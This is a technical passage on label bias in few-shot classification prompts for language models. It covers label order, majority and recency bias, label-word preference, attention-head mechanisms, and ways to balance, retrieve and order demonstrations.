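Many prompts also name the possible labels in an instruction, such as "Classify the email as Question or Complaint". The order of these labels is easy to confuse with the order of the demonstrations. To test its effect, one can change the instruction to "Complaint or Question", keep the demonstrations in the same order, and count the predictions that change. With more than two labels, one can rotate the list so that each label takes each position in turn.

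The reversal test by Wang and colleagues is similar but changes more than the order of the list. In the original prompt, 1 means very negative and 5 means very positive. The reversed prompt swaps these meanings and changes the number on every demonstration to match. A flip could come from the order of the list, a preference for a particular number, or a tendency to treat 5 as the best score. The flip rates of 8.5% to 19.5% are therefore a combined effect.

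Changes in predictions also need to be compared with noise. With randomness switched on, reversing the numbers changed between 9.5% and 21% of predictions, while running the same prompt twice changed up to 16%. The effect of the reversal was clearly larger than the noise in six of the ten models. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, reversal changed 21% of predictions and repetition changed 16%, a difference that could be due to chance.

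When the team replaced the numbers with words such as "very negative", the flip rate for Qwen3-8B rose by almost 60 points, although accuracy in the normal order went up slightly. The jump probably reflects the test more than the model. Reversing the labels on the demonstrations would attach "very positive" to very negative sentences, so a model that kept using the words in their ordinary sense would count as having flipped. The result therefore doesn't show that word labels are unstable when only the list order changes.

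Mina and colleagues ran a cleaner test on DBpedia, with eight labels in the instruction and no demonstrations. With the labels in their usual order, the models favoured Company, which was listed first, and Book, which was listed last. When the team shuffled the list for every text, the preference for Company disappeared, so it must have come from the label's position. The preference for Book remained. Since neither list order nor demonstrations can explain it, it must come from how the models handle the word itself or the texts.

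## Finding the cause: label words, subject matter and attention to demonstrations

Some skews, like the preference for Book that Mina and colleagues found, appear without any demonstrations, while others disappear when the demonstrations change. Fixing a skew requires knowing which kind it is. Four checks help: running the prompt without demonstrations, inserting a content-free input, inserting random words from the task's texts, and changing the label words.

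### Four checks on one prompt

Take the manufacturer's email classifier again, with the labels Question and Complaint. The checks are easiest to compare in log-odds:

$$\ell = \log \frac{p(\text{Complaint})}{p(\text{Question})}$$

Zero means no lean, 1 means a 73% probability of Complaint, and 3 means 95%.

The first check is to remove the demonstrations and run the rest of the prompt on equal numbers of questions and complaints. If the model still leans toward Complaint, the cause must be the label words, the template or the emails. This check has to use the label-word probabilities, because a model that has seen no labels rarely writes one. In 47 of the 50 settings where Guo and Yuan let models write an answer without demonstrations, at least 98% of the answers matched neither label. An instruction that names the labels would help, but the order of the names can also bias the model.

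The second check restores the demonstrations and puts a content-free input where the email would go. In the two-review prompt from Zhao and colleagues, GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8% Positive, a log-odds of 0.48. That figure combines the effects of everything in the prompt. The prompt had one demonstration per class, so majority-label bias can't explain the lean toward Positive. Recency might, because the last label was Positive, and so might a preference for the word "Positive" or the wording of the two reviews. Two more runs would narrow this down, one with the demonstrations reversed and one with "N/A" and no demonstrations.

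"N/A" may also be biased itself. Fei and colleagues used it to correct the predictions of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three sentiment datasets, and the correction pushed predictions slightly toward Positive. A longer string of "N/A"s pushed them further, while the same number of random English words did not. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three placeholders, which reduces the effect of any one placeholder's bias but can't remove a bias that all three share.

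For the third check, Fei and colleagues build a string as long as an average text by drawing words at random from the task's own texts. The string has no grammar and little meaning, but it keeps the vocabulary of the subject. They average the class probabilities over 20 such strings, and find that 50 unlabelled texts supply enough words. Comparing the result with that from equally long strings of random English words isolates the effect of the subject matter.

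The fourth check changes the label words. The tester can use neutral labels, such as X for questions and Y for complaints, then reverse them. If the model still leans toward the same letter, the lean comes from the label; if it still leans toward the same class, the lean comes from the emails or the demonstrations. Exchanging "Question" and "Complaint" is a poor test because the ordinary meanings of the words then conflict with the demonstrations. The tester can also try a near-synonym, such as "Grievance", to see how much depends on one word.

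Here are invented results for the email classifier:

| Prompt | Text to classify | Log-odds | Probability of Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | Random English words | 0.4 | 60% |
| Eight demonstrations | Random English words | 1.0 | 73% |
| Eight demonstrations | Random words from the emails | 1.9 | 87% |

The label words and template account for 0.4, the demonstrations add 0.6, and the vocabulary of the emails adds 0.9. Rebalancing the demonstrations would therefore leave most of the skew in place. The split is approximate because it assumes that the effects add up, whereas demonstrations can change how a model responds to the label words as well as adding their own bias.

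### Three sources of label bias

The checks correspond closely to a typology by Fei and colleagues. A few-shot classifier chooses a label name *y* for a text *x* in a context *C*, and each of these can introduce a bias:

- Vanilla-label bias, or label-word preference, comes from the label name.
- Context-label bias comes from the prompt. It includes majority-label and recency bias, and any effect of the template.
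- Domain-label bias comes from the subject matter of the texts.

Their example of domain-label bias is a model that decides from medical notes whether a patient is sick or healthy. Medical vocabulary appears more often in writing about illness, so the notes may push the model toward "sick" even when the patient is well. Fei and colleagues measure this bias as the distance between the class probabilities for random English words and those for random words from the task:

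$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y \mid x_{\text{English}}) - P(y \mid x_{\text{task}})\right|$$

When classifying tweets as "hate" or "neutral", GPT-J gave the two labels about equal probability if the input was random English words. If the input was random words from the tweets, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05, so its bias toward "hate" was about 0.45, measured from an even split.

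Some lean toward "hate" is reasonable here, because words drawn at random from hateful and harmless tweets will often include a hateful one. But GPT-J also labelled most of the real tweets as hateful, whichever demonstrations were in the prompt, although the two classes were nearly equal in size. Across 24 datasets, the bias was largest on detection tasks such as hate speech and smallest on tasks where the model judges whether one statement follows from another. The bias was small for film reviews and larger for financial statements and poems, which suggests that unusual vocabulary makes it worse.

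Adding demonstrations did not eliminate domain-label bias. On three tweet-detection tasks, GPT-J's average macro-F1 was 56.0 with no demonstrations, 50.8 with eight and 53.7 with sixteen. GPT-3 scored 51.5, 47.4 and 48.0 with the same numbers of demonstrations. Reif and Schwartz found that eight demonstrations reduce skew on average, but users can't count on that when their task has a strong domain-label bias.

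Changing the label words did remove domain-label bias. When Fei and colleagues replaced "neutral" and "hate" with "favor" and "against", or with X and Y, it made little difference whether the random words came from the tweets or from English at large. The bias therefore depends on both the texts and the label words. Hostile vocabulary is associated with the word "hate" but not with the letter X. GPT-J's uncorrected scores were better with the less relevant labels, but its best score came from "neutral" and "hate" after a correction to the probabilities. A vague label avoids the misleading association but also loses the information the model has about the original word.

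### Common words and long labels

The best-known evidence that label words matter comes from DBpedia, where the 14 classes are equally common. Without demonstrations, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Zhao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between how often GPT-3 predicted each label and how often the word appears in Google's word counts. With only 14 classes, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9. Common words probably have an advantage, but frequency can't be the whole explanation. The classes also differ in how closely their texts resemble those of other classes. For example, a text about a singer may well mention albums.

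Label length can also bias the model towards a class when the labels have several tokens. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* tested Llama 3.1 8B, without demonstrations, on classifying Yahoo questions by topic. When each label's score was the product of its token probabilities, the model predicted short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Averaging over the tokens spread the predictions more evenly across label lengths, but the model then predicted "Business & Finance" too often.

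The second problem arises because the end of a familiar phrase is easy to predict. Suppose the model gives "Health" a probability of 0.10 and "Business" only 0.02, but gives "&" 0.90 after "Business" and "Finance" 0.95 after "Business &". The product for the long label is 0.017, so "Health" scores higher. Averaging log probabilities is equivalent to taking the geometric mean, which is 0.26 for the long label, so "Business & Finance" now scores higher. Its last two tokens raise the average, although they give no evidence about the question's category.

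A user can check for this by scoring the same texts under both rules. If the favoured class changes with the scoring rule, the demonstrations are not the main problem.

### Label collapse with balanced demonstrations

Guo and Yuan's study, published in October 2026, is the largest test of how label words skew few-shot prompts. They studied label collapse, in which a model gives the same label whatever the text, in five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B generate text from left to right, like most language models. LLaDA-8B-Base, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and iLLaDA-8B-Base are diffusion models, which start from a blank answer and fill it in over several rounds.

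The team tried 20 pairs of label words on film reviews from SST-2 and on safety-related statements. They arranged the same demonstrations in four ways: alternating labels (PNPN), grouped by class (PPNN), in blocks of three (PPPNNN) and shuffled. Most prompts had between 4 and 30 demonstrations, and they tested each setting on 200 texts. For ten of the pairs, including strong/weak and fast/slow, they reused the film reviews and changed only the label words.

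The table shows the share of answers that used the first word of the pair when the prompt contained eight alternating demonstrations. An accurate classifier would use that word about 50% of the time.

| Label words | LLaDA-Base | iLLaDA | LLaDA-Instruct | Llama-3 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| circle / square | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| positive / negative | 89% | 50% | 90% | 91% | 88% |
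| fast / slow | 100% | 49% | 100% | 95% | 53% |
| safe / unsafe | 35% | 0% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| strong / weak | 49% | 48% | 47% | 59% | 48% |

The label pair circle/square collapsed in 170 of 172 settings with at least four demonstrations, and strong/weak was the only pair that worked for all five models. Majority-label bias can't explain the collapses with eight demonstrations, because each label appears four times. Label length doesn't explain the collapses either, because they also occurred with new/old and moral/immoral, pairs whose two words have the same number of tokens in every model.

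To find the cause of the collapses, Guo and Yuan used the first of the four checks. They measured separation, the log-odds of the two label words, with no demonstrations. The model's lean toward one label word matched the direction of the later collapse in 33 of 45 cases, where a case is one model with one word pair. Among leans with log-odds above 1, it matched in 24 of 29. When they also removed the text, leaving only "Answer:" in the prompt, the lean matched in 28 of 37 cases. Word frequency predicted the direction no better than chance, getting 7 of 14 right among cases where one word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other. Fourteen cases is a small sample, but the results suggest that measuring a model's lean is more useful than looking up word counts.

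However, 50% is probably too low a benchmark for the 33 of 45 (73%). With eight alternating demonstrations, 48 of the 52 collapses were to the first word of the pair. If the leans without demonstrations also favoured the first word three times out of four, the leans and collapses would agree about 71% of the time even if they were unrelated. It is hard to tell why the collapses were so often to the first word, because each word always stood for the same class, and in these prompts the first word also opened the sequence of labels and the second closed it. Swapping the words between the classes, as in the fourth check, would have separated these explanations.

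Demonstrations can also reverse a lean. Without demonstrations, iLLaDA gave "safe" an average probability of 61%. With four or more, it never predicted "safe" in any of the 51 settings. In a follow-up with four classes, the word the model favoured without demonstrations matched the label its predictions later collapsed onto in only 144 of 435 settings, or 33%, when guessing would give 25%. A run without demonstrations is good evidence that a lean exists, but it can't reliably predict how the model will respond to the full prompt.

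Some results contradict majority-label and recency bias. An alternating prompt with an odd number of demonstrations ends on the label word it started with and includes that word one extra time, so both biases should lead to more answers with that word. Llama-3 did the opposite on true/false. It answered "true" 79% to 91% of the time after even numbers of demonstrations from ten upwards, but only 28% to 44% of the time after odd numbers.

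Guo and Yuan do not explain this pattern, but the model may simply be continuing the sequence of labels. After true, false, true, false, the next label in the sequence is "true", and after one more demonstration it is "false". The same idea partly fits ancient/modern. Three of the models collapsed to "ancient" with alternating labels, and all five collapsed to "modern" when the labels were grouped by class, so that the prompt ended in one long run of "modern". With twelve demonstrations in blocks of three, the prompt also ends in "modern", but the sequence would continue with "ancient". In that case LLaDA-Instruct answered "ancient" 86% of the time, while LLaDA-Base and iLLaDA gave the two labels about equally often. The idea does not fit positive/negative or circle/square, where the models leaned the same way after odd and even numbers of demonstrations. For those pairs, the obvious candidate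 is a preference for the word itself.

The weakest part of the study is its result on ordinary sentiment labels. With alternating "positive" and "negative" labels, accuracy on SST-2 was between 48% and 52% for three of the models, and between 50% and 78% for Qwen3.5. This is surprising because Zhao and colleagues report 93.6% for the largest GPT-3 with four demonstrations, and in 2024 the much older Llama-7B reached about 89% even when the labels were "foo" and "bar". An error in the answer key can't explain the low scores, because iLLaDA scored 87% to 96% with the same labels. The other models could evidently tell positive reviews from negative ones too, since they did well with the labels "strong" and "weak".

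The prompt is a more likely cause. An earlier version of Guo and Yuan's template had a space after the final "Answer:", which changed the direction of the bias. The study is convincing evidence that label words can make an otherwise working prompt fail, but its collapse rates may therefore not carry over to other templates. Guo and Yuan acknowledge that they have only observational evidence that the direction of a collapse comes from a bias the model already had.

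### How attention turns labels into a prediction

Majority-label and recency bias need a different kind of explanation, since they depend on what the model does with the demonstrations. Language models of this type process a prompt in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, small components that move information from one position in the text to another. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, proposed the following account:

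1. In the earlier layers, each label position collects information about the text that it labels.
2. The final position, where the answer will go, collects information about the new text.
3. In later layers, certain heads compare the final position with each label position and give closer matches more weight.
4. The heads copy information about the labels to the final position in proportion to those weights, which makes the matching label word more probable.

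If *s<sub>j</sub>* is a head's score for label position *j*, the weight of that position and the total for class *y* are

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}, \qquad A_y = \sum_{j:\, y_j = y} \alpha_j .$$

The score depends on how well the texts match and on how far back the label is. The table shows some small cases with four demonstrations, ignoring attention to anything except the labels. The second column gives *e<sup>s</sup>* for each label in turn.

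| Labels | Relative weights | Situation | Total for Positive | Total for Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPNN | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Neutral text | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| PPPN | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Neutral text | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| PPNN | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Neutral text, later labels count more | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| PPPN | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Neutral text, later labels count more | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| PPPN | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Neutral text, later labels count far more | 0.47 | 0.53 |
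| PPPN | 1, 1, 1, 3 | Text matches the negative demonstration | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A label that appears three times receives three shares of attention, which produces majority-label bias. Extra weight on later positions produces recency bias, which can overturn a three-to-one majority only if the last label gets more weight than the other three combined. In the final row, the text matches the negative demonstration much better than it matches any positive one, but the three positive labels together still get as much weight as the negative label.

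Yu and Ananiadou looked for these shifts in Llama-7B and GPT-J on five two-class tasks. They used the labels "foo" and "bar" so the models had to learn the classes from the demonstrations. When they removed one of the two "foo" demonstrations, the total attention on "foo" fell and the attention on "bar" rose. This is weak evidence, because attention weights must add up to one and would shift that way in almost any head that attends to labels. Their test of position is more informative, because moving the "foo" demonstrations from the end of the prompt to the beginning changed neither label's frequency, yet attention still shifted from "foo" to "bar".

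Later work supports the idea that particular heads specialise in labels. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025), the head most involved in recognising the set of possible labels on SST-2 attended to the demonstration labels, while the head most involved in choosing the right label attended mainly to the new text. Heads of the first kind overlapped more across datasets, so a copying tendency may well carry over between tasks.

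Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested the attention sum itself and found a limit to it. For a head facing *N* labels, of which *n* belong to the class of the new text, the sum predicts that the matching labels receive a share

$$m = \frac{n\,w}{n\,w + (N-n) + r},$$

where *w* is the weight of a matching label relative to a non-matching one, and *r* is the weight of everything else. Much of *r* belongs to the first position in the prompt, where heads place attention that they don't use. With prompts of twelve demonstrations, the formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen3-4B and 124 of 125 in Llama-3.2-3B.

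On longer prompts, the formula overestimated how much attention over 90% of heads gave to the matching labels. If *w* is 3 and *r* is 12, it predicts that the share should rise from 0.50 with six matching labels out of twelve to 0.56 with nine out of eighteen. One head put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine, as if it had a fixed amount to divide among them. Half the labels matched in both prompts, so for this head the proportion of matching labels mattered more than their number. This suggests that majority-label bias may depend on proportions rather than counts, but the evidence is weak because the prompts in this test always had equal numbers of each label.

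### Interventions on attention heads and neurons

Attention can accompany a prediction without causing it, so researchers test causation by changing part of the network while it runs and checking whether the prediction changes.

Gao and Gao did this in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, again mostly with invented labels. In Qwen3-4B they identified about 90 "reader" heads, which match the new text to the labels. They then replaced the output of 20 readers with its average, which removes what those heads contribute to a particular prompt. This lowered the log-odds of the correct label by 0.74, while doing the same to 20 random heads from the same layers changed them by only 0.02.

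The readers' scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 from the first label to the last, which gives the last label about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. The full model does not show this recency bias, because about two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, suppress whichever label came last. Disabling the brakes raised the log-odds of the correct label by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for random heads, and left the model biased toward the last label.

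Parts of a model can therefore favor recent labels even when its answers show no recency bias. Differences in how strongly some attention heads counteract the bias might explain why it is strong in some models and nearly absent in others. With six demonstrations, these heads in Qwen3-4B overcorrected and pushed the model away from the last label. Overcorrection could also contribute to the odd and even pattern in the label-collapse study, but nobody has tested these heads on that study's prompts.

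Reordering the twelve demonstrations did not change the average log-odds of the correct label, but it shifted the log-odds by more than 1 on half of the prompts. The intervention had removed the model's overall preference for the last label, but the model was still sensitive to order.

The same experiments show that copying depends on repetition. With invented labels and one demonstration per class, the model found the right label about 20% of the time. This rose to 60% to 80% with two demonstrations per class and 96% with six. Gao and Gao traced part of this effect to attention heads that detect a repeated label. When no label repeats, the reader heads put most of their attention on the start of the prompt and don't copy any particular label.

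When the labels were ordinary words that described the classes, the readers and brakes accounted for only the part of the prediction that depended on the demonstrations. The part that depended on the meaning of the words came from elsewhere in the network. This supports treating label-word preference as a separate cause, and it may explain why rearranging the demonstrations does not help with a label pair such as circle/square.

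Liu studied the extreme case in which all eight demonstrations have the label "cat" and the new text describes a dog. Liu used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another. Liu ran Pythia-1B on the same text with balanced demonstrations and copied the attention outputs of three layers into the all-cat run. The probability of "dog" rose from 4.8% to 43.1%, compared with 44.3% in the balanced run. The choice of layers mattered, since the 560 possible sets of three layers recovered only 18% of the gap between the two runs on average.

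Patching just four heads recovered 87.6%. But switching off the heads that contributed most directly to "cat" did not restore "dog", and it lowered accuracy with balanced demonstrations. The network can apparently copy a label in several ways, so deleting a few heads is unlikely to be a practical fix.

The copying does not require a single dominant label. Liu also labelled the demonstrations with a mixture of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the correct answer. When Liu decoded the intermediate layers of Llama-3.2-1B, layers 9 to 11 gave the right answer nearly every time, even when every demonstration was labelled "cat". By layer 14, accuracy with the all-"cat" demonstrations had fallen to zero, compared with 49% for balanced demonstrations. Guo and Yuan likewise found that the bias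 in Llama-3 appeared only in the last few layers.

*Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) intervened on individual neurons instead of heads. Removing the neurons most closely linked to copying from the demonstrations improved few-shot results in several small models. This supports copying as a cause of few-shot errors in general, but the reported tasks, which include finding antonyms and capitalising letters, don't measure its effect on classification.

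Yu and Ananiadou come closest to testing the causes of majority-label and recency bias directly. They located 12 attention heads in each model, six that promote "foo" and six that promote "bar". Setting the relevant six to zero cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. In Llama-7B, removing the "foo" heads reduced accuracy to almost nothing on texts whose correct label was "foo" and raised it from 89% to 99% on texts whose correct label was "bar". A model that had predicted the two labels fairly evenly now nearly always answered "bar", which is strong evidence that these heads help determine which label the model predicts.

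They then tried to reduce each bias through the same heads. Strengthening the signal from the scarcer label reduced the accuracy shifts caused by a missing demonstration by 22% on average. This is weak evidence about the cause, since boosting the scarcer label should offset a majority-label bias wherever it comes from. Removing the effect of position from the 12 heads is a better test, because it should help only if position affects the prediction through those heads. Doing so reduced the variation in the heads' attention between orders by about 39%, but the variation in accuracy by only 17%. The effect of position on these heads therefore causes a fairly small part of the order effects in the two models. Yu and Ananiadou suspect that much of the rest arises in earlier layers, where position already affects what the model gathers from each demonstration.

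## Choosing and ordering demonstrations

Someone building a classifier can always change the demonstrations, but can rarely edit the model's attention heads. They have to decide whether to use demonstrations, how many to use in total and per class, which texts to include, and what order to put them in. Each choice can raise overall accuracy while worsening performance on one class, so the builder should compare the options' results for each class, using labelled texts that aren't in the prompt.

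### Whether to use demonstrations, and how many

A prompt without demonstrations has no majority label or last label for the model to copy. But it gives no information about the classes beyond their names, and Reif and Schwartz found the worst skew in the 2023 models they tested with two demonstrations or none. Newer models may need demonstrations less. In Dwivedi and Soni's test on news topics, Llama 3.3 70B did much worse with two demonstrations than with none. A prompt without demonstrations is therefore a useful baseline. If demonstrations teach the model the task, accuracy should rise above that baseline in most classes. If it rises in some and falls in others, the demonstrations are probably just shifting the bias from some classes to others.

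Adding more demonstrations helps up to a point. Reif and Schwartz found that eight were enough for most of the reduction in skew they measured. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *More is not always better?*, report that performance levels off and eventually declines as the number of demonstrations grows from a few to many. The total matters less than the number per class. Eight demonstrations allow four examples of each class in a two-class task, but they can't cover all 14 classes of DBpedia.

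Leaving out a single class can be costly. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete In-Context Learning*, tested this with pictures instead of texts, asking a model to sort images into ten classes. Accuracy was 86.7% without demonstrations, 93.7% when the pool of demonstrations covered every class, and 88.5% when one class was missing. The loss of 5.2 points looks modest, but each class makes up a tenth of the benchmark. If the whole loss fell on the missing class, accuracy there dropped by 52 points. (The paper also gives 88.5% for a pool with only one class, which is hard to square with its statement that accuracy falls gradually as classes disappear.)

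A builder who has no example of some class can try the remedy from the same paper, which turns each label into a yes/no answer for every class. A complaint becomes "not Question, Complaint, not Injury". If the model answers yes for exactly one class, that is the prediction; otherwise a second call decides. But if Injury is the missing class, every demonstration contains "not Injury", and Liu's models collapsed on that kind of one-sided prompt. The second call can't help if the model wrongly answers yes for exactly one other class, because that answer is accepted immediately.

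### Balancing the classes

Balanced sampling means drawing the same number of demonstrations from each class. The usual alternative, drawing at random from all labelled texts, often misses rare classes. In the emotion dataset from the TweetEval benchmark, only 8.7% of test tweets express optimism, so eight demonstrations drawn at random from a pool with similar class proportions would miss that class about half the time.

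*Low-resource classification of mobility functioning information in clinical sentences* (2023) used equal numbers of positive and negative sentences in prompts with two, four or eight demonstrations to avoid majority-label bias. For prompts with only one demonstration, which can't be balanced, the team chose a positive sentence because it had given higher accuracy in preliminary tests.

One example per class is the smallest balanced prompt. In Lin and You's experiments, it reduced the gaps between classes but gave slightly lower overall accuracy than five random demonstrations. Two per class may be safer when the label words give little information about the classes, because the models that Gao and Gao studied copied labels much more reliably once each label appeared twice.

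Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues, in *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, a 2025 conference paper, tested balance and order together. Their method, Class-few-shot, puts one, two or three examples of every class in the prompt. It can arrange the classes from most to least common or the reverse, and either group each class's examples or alternate between classes. For TweetEval with two examples per class, the two common-to-rare arrangements are:

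- Sequential: anger, anger, sadness, sadness, joy, joy, optimism, optimism.
- Alternating: anger, sadness, joy, optimism, anger, sadness, joy, optimism.

The team ran three instruction-tuned models on four datasets, with ten random draws of demonstrations per setting. Each draw supplied the same examples to every arrangement, so differences between arrangements came from order alone. For comparison, they also ran ordinary few-shot prompts with the same total number of randomly drawn examples. These are the F1 scores on optimism, the rarest class in TweetEval:

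| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.3 70B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary few-shot | 0.568 | 0.439 | 0.619 | 0.542 |
| Balanced, random order | 0.618 | 0.497 | 0.628 | 0.581 |
| Balanced, rare to common, sequential | 0.597 | 0.496 | 0.616 | 0.570 |
| Balanced, rare to common, alternating | 0.604 | 0.502 | 0.628 | 0.578 |
| Balanced, common to rare, sequential | 0.633 | 0.505 | 0.637 | 0.592 |
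| Balanced, common to rare, alternating | 0.621 | 0.481 | 0.632 | 0.578 |

The best arrangement gained five points, about four from balancing the classes and about one from ordering them. All three models did best on the optimistic class when the demonstrations ended with a run of optimistic tweets, as recency bias would predict. The largest model gained least from balancing, and with one balanced arrangement it scored slightly lower than with the ordinary prompt.

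Szczęsny and colleagues list the effect on the most common class among their contributions, but their class-level table covers only the rarest class. In all three models, the arrangement that scored best on optimism had the lowest overall score on TweetEval of the five balanced arrangements. The differences are only about a point, but they suggest that scores on the more common emotions fell as the score on optimism rose.

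The paper recommends the alternating common-to-rare arrangement, which had the best average across datasets for both Llama models, but the evidence for it is weak. It gained 1.5 points over a balanced prompt in random order for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.5 for Mixtral and 0.7 for Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the 1.5 comes from one sarcasm dataset, where the gain was 4.6 points. That dataset is split 54 to 46, and another is split exactly in half, so "common to rare" is little more than a fixed order of labels in those two datasets. A builder can reasonably adopt balanced prompts based on this study and treat the best order as an open question for each task.

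### Choosing similar texts

Similarity retrieval picks new demonstrations for every text. Given a pool *D* of labelled texts and a score *s* for how similar two texts are, it keeps the *K* texts most similar to the new text *x<sub>q</sub>*:

$$C_q = \operatorname{TopK}_{(x_i,\, y_i) \in D}\; s(x_q, x_i).$$

The score does not depend on the labels *y<sub>i</sub>*, so the retrieved examples may not be balanced across classes. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) found that a positive text tends to retrieve mostly positive examples, and that models frequently answer with the label of the retrieved examples. Retrieval therefore often fills the prompt with nearest neighbours that mostly share the text's correct label, and majority-label bias pushes the model toward that label.

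The vote can favour the wrong class when the right one is rare in the pool. Suppose the manufacturer has 1,000 labelled emails, of which 50 report an injury. A new email describes a burn from a kettle. If 20% of the injury reports and 3% of the other emails closely resemble it, the close matches are 10 injury reports and about 28 others, many of them complaints about kettles. A prompt with eight of these matches would contain about two injury reports, even though an injury report is nearly seven times as likely as any other email to be a match. The results for each class would then show low accuracy on the rare class, with most of its misclassified examples labelled as the common class it most resembles.

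Retrieving the same number of texts from each class, the obvious way to correct an imbalance, can lower accuracy. When Gao and colleagues did this with a pool whose common classes were 100 times as large as its rare ones, average accuracy fell from 45.1% to 42.5%. Repeating the rare examples until the classes were equal in size instead raised it slightly, to 46.3%. The test sets were balanced, so the drop can't be put down to favouring rare classes. Forcing balance replaces close matches with less relevant texts and removes the information in the neighbours' labels. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (2023) also lists balancing among the changes that failed to improve on plain retrieval.

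A milder correction multiplies each similarity score by a weight for the text's class. A standard formula for the weight of a class with *n<sub>j</sub>* of the pool's *N* texts is

$$w_j = \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha^{n_j}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

In a pool of 900 questions and 100 complaints, this gives a complaint 6.2 times the weight of a question. If similarity scores range from 0.5 to 0.9, every complaint then outranks every question, and the prompt favours complaints instead of questions. Gao and colleagues add a correction to each class's weight, found by trial and error on a balanced set of 100 labelled texts. In one set of experiments, this raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%.

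Retrieval matters most when there are many classes. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, compared demonstrations chosen at random with those retrieved by shared keywords and by meaning. The differences narrowed from about 32 demonstrations onward when there were two classes, but random choice continued to perform worse when there were more.

*Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) cautions that similar texts are not always the most useful demonstrations. In *Easier to Judge than to Find*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate usefulness directly by training a small model to predict whether a randomly drawn set of demonstrations will lead to the right answer for a given text. They try random sets until the small model accepts one, and flag the text if it accepts none. Average accuracy on five classification datasets was up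 to 3.4% better than with earlier trained selection methods, but the average doesn't show which classes gained.

*Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (2022) identified sets of examples that performed well even though every example had the same label. Such sets are exceptions, and finding them takes a search, so a builder choosing a fixed prompt by hand should still balance the classes.

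### Choosing an order without labels

Once the demonstrations are fixed, their order can still change accuracy about as much as choosing different ones. Because most bad orders give nearly every text the same label, Lu and colleagues look for orders that spread the predictions more evenly. Their method needs no data beyond the demonstrations:

1. Write a prompt for each order of the demonstrations.
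2. Let the model continue each prompt, so that it invents further examples in the same format. For film reviews, one of its inventions was "not sure where to even begin".
3. Pool the invented texts and discard the labels that the model gave them, since those may be wrong. The result is the probe set *D*.
4. Classify every probe text with every prompt, and score each order by the entropy of the results.

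Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread. If *p<sub>m</sub>(v)* is the share of probe texts to which order *m* gives label *v*, then

$$\text{GlobalE}_m = -\sum_{v} p_m(v) \log p_m(v).$$

With two classes and natural logarithms, an order for which the model's predictions split 50/50 scores −(0.5 log 0.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) = 0.693, the maximum. A 90/10 split scores −(0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.325, and an order for which the model always predicts the same label scores zero.

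A variant called LocalE computes the entropy of the class probabilities for each text and then averages over texts:

$$\text{LocalE}_m = -\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{v} P(v \mid x, m) \log P(v \mid x, m).$$

LocalE penalises confidence, which is a less direct sign of bias. Suppose one order gives the right class a probability of 99% on every text of a balanced set. Its GlobalE is 0.693, but its LocalE is 0.056. Another order gives every text a 60% probability of Positive, so it never predicts Negative and is useless as a classifier. Its GlobalE is zero, but its LocalE is 0.673, so selecting by LocalE would favour it over the accurate order.

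Lu and colleagues kept the four highest-scoring orders out of 24 and averaged their accuracy. Across eleven benchmarks and six GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, GlobalE improved on the average order by 13% and LocalE by 9.6% in relative terms, so an accuracy of 60% would rise to about 68% with GlobalE. The gains depend heavily on the model. Averaged over the benchmarks, GlobalE raised accuracy from 57.5% to 67.0% for the GPT-2 model with 0.8 billion parameters, but only from 80.6% to 81.7% for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A builder using a strong model will probably get closer to the smaller gain.

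Another option that needs no extra labels is to set aside some of the demonstrations for testing, but with only four demonstrations, that leaves very little to test on. On SST-2 with the same GPT-2 model, splitting them in half gave 75.1% accuracy, barely above the 74.5% average across orders and far below GlobalE's 84.8%.

### When an even split is wrong

GlobalE scores are highest when the predicted labels are evenly split, even if the texts themselves are not. Suppose 90% of a firm's emails are questions and 10% are complaints. On a sample with this mix, a perfect classifier scores 0.325, while one that labels half the emails Complaint scores 0.693 even though at least 40% of its answers are wrong. The probe texts the model generates may avoid this problem if balanced demonstrations lead it to generate a balanced set, but nobody knows their true mix because they have no reliable labels.

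Xu, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Example Ordering Guided by Label Distributions*, replace the even split with the real one. Their method needs *M* unlabelled texts, *x<sub>1</sub>* to *x<sub>M</sub>*, and an estimate *Q* of the class shares. For each order *π*, it averages the class probabilities over these texts and measures the distance *d* of the averages from *Q*:

$$\bar{p}_{\pi}(y) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p(y \mid x_m, \pi), \qquad d(\pi) = \sum_{y} \bar{p}_{\pi}(y) \log \frac{\bar{p}_{\pi}(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

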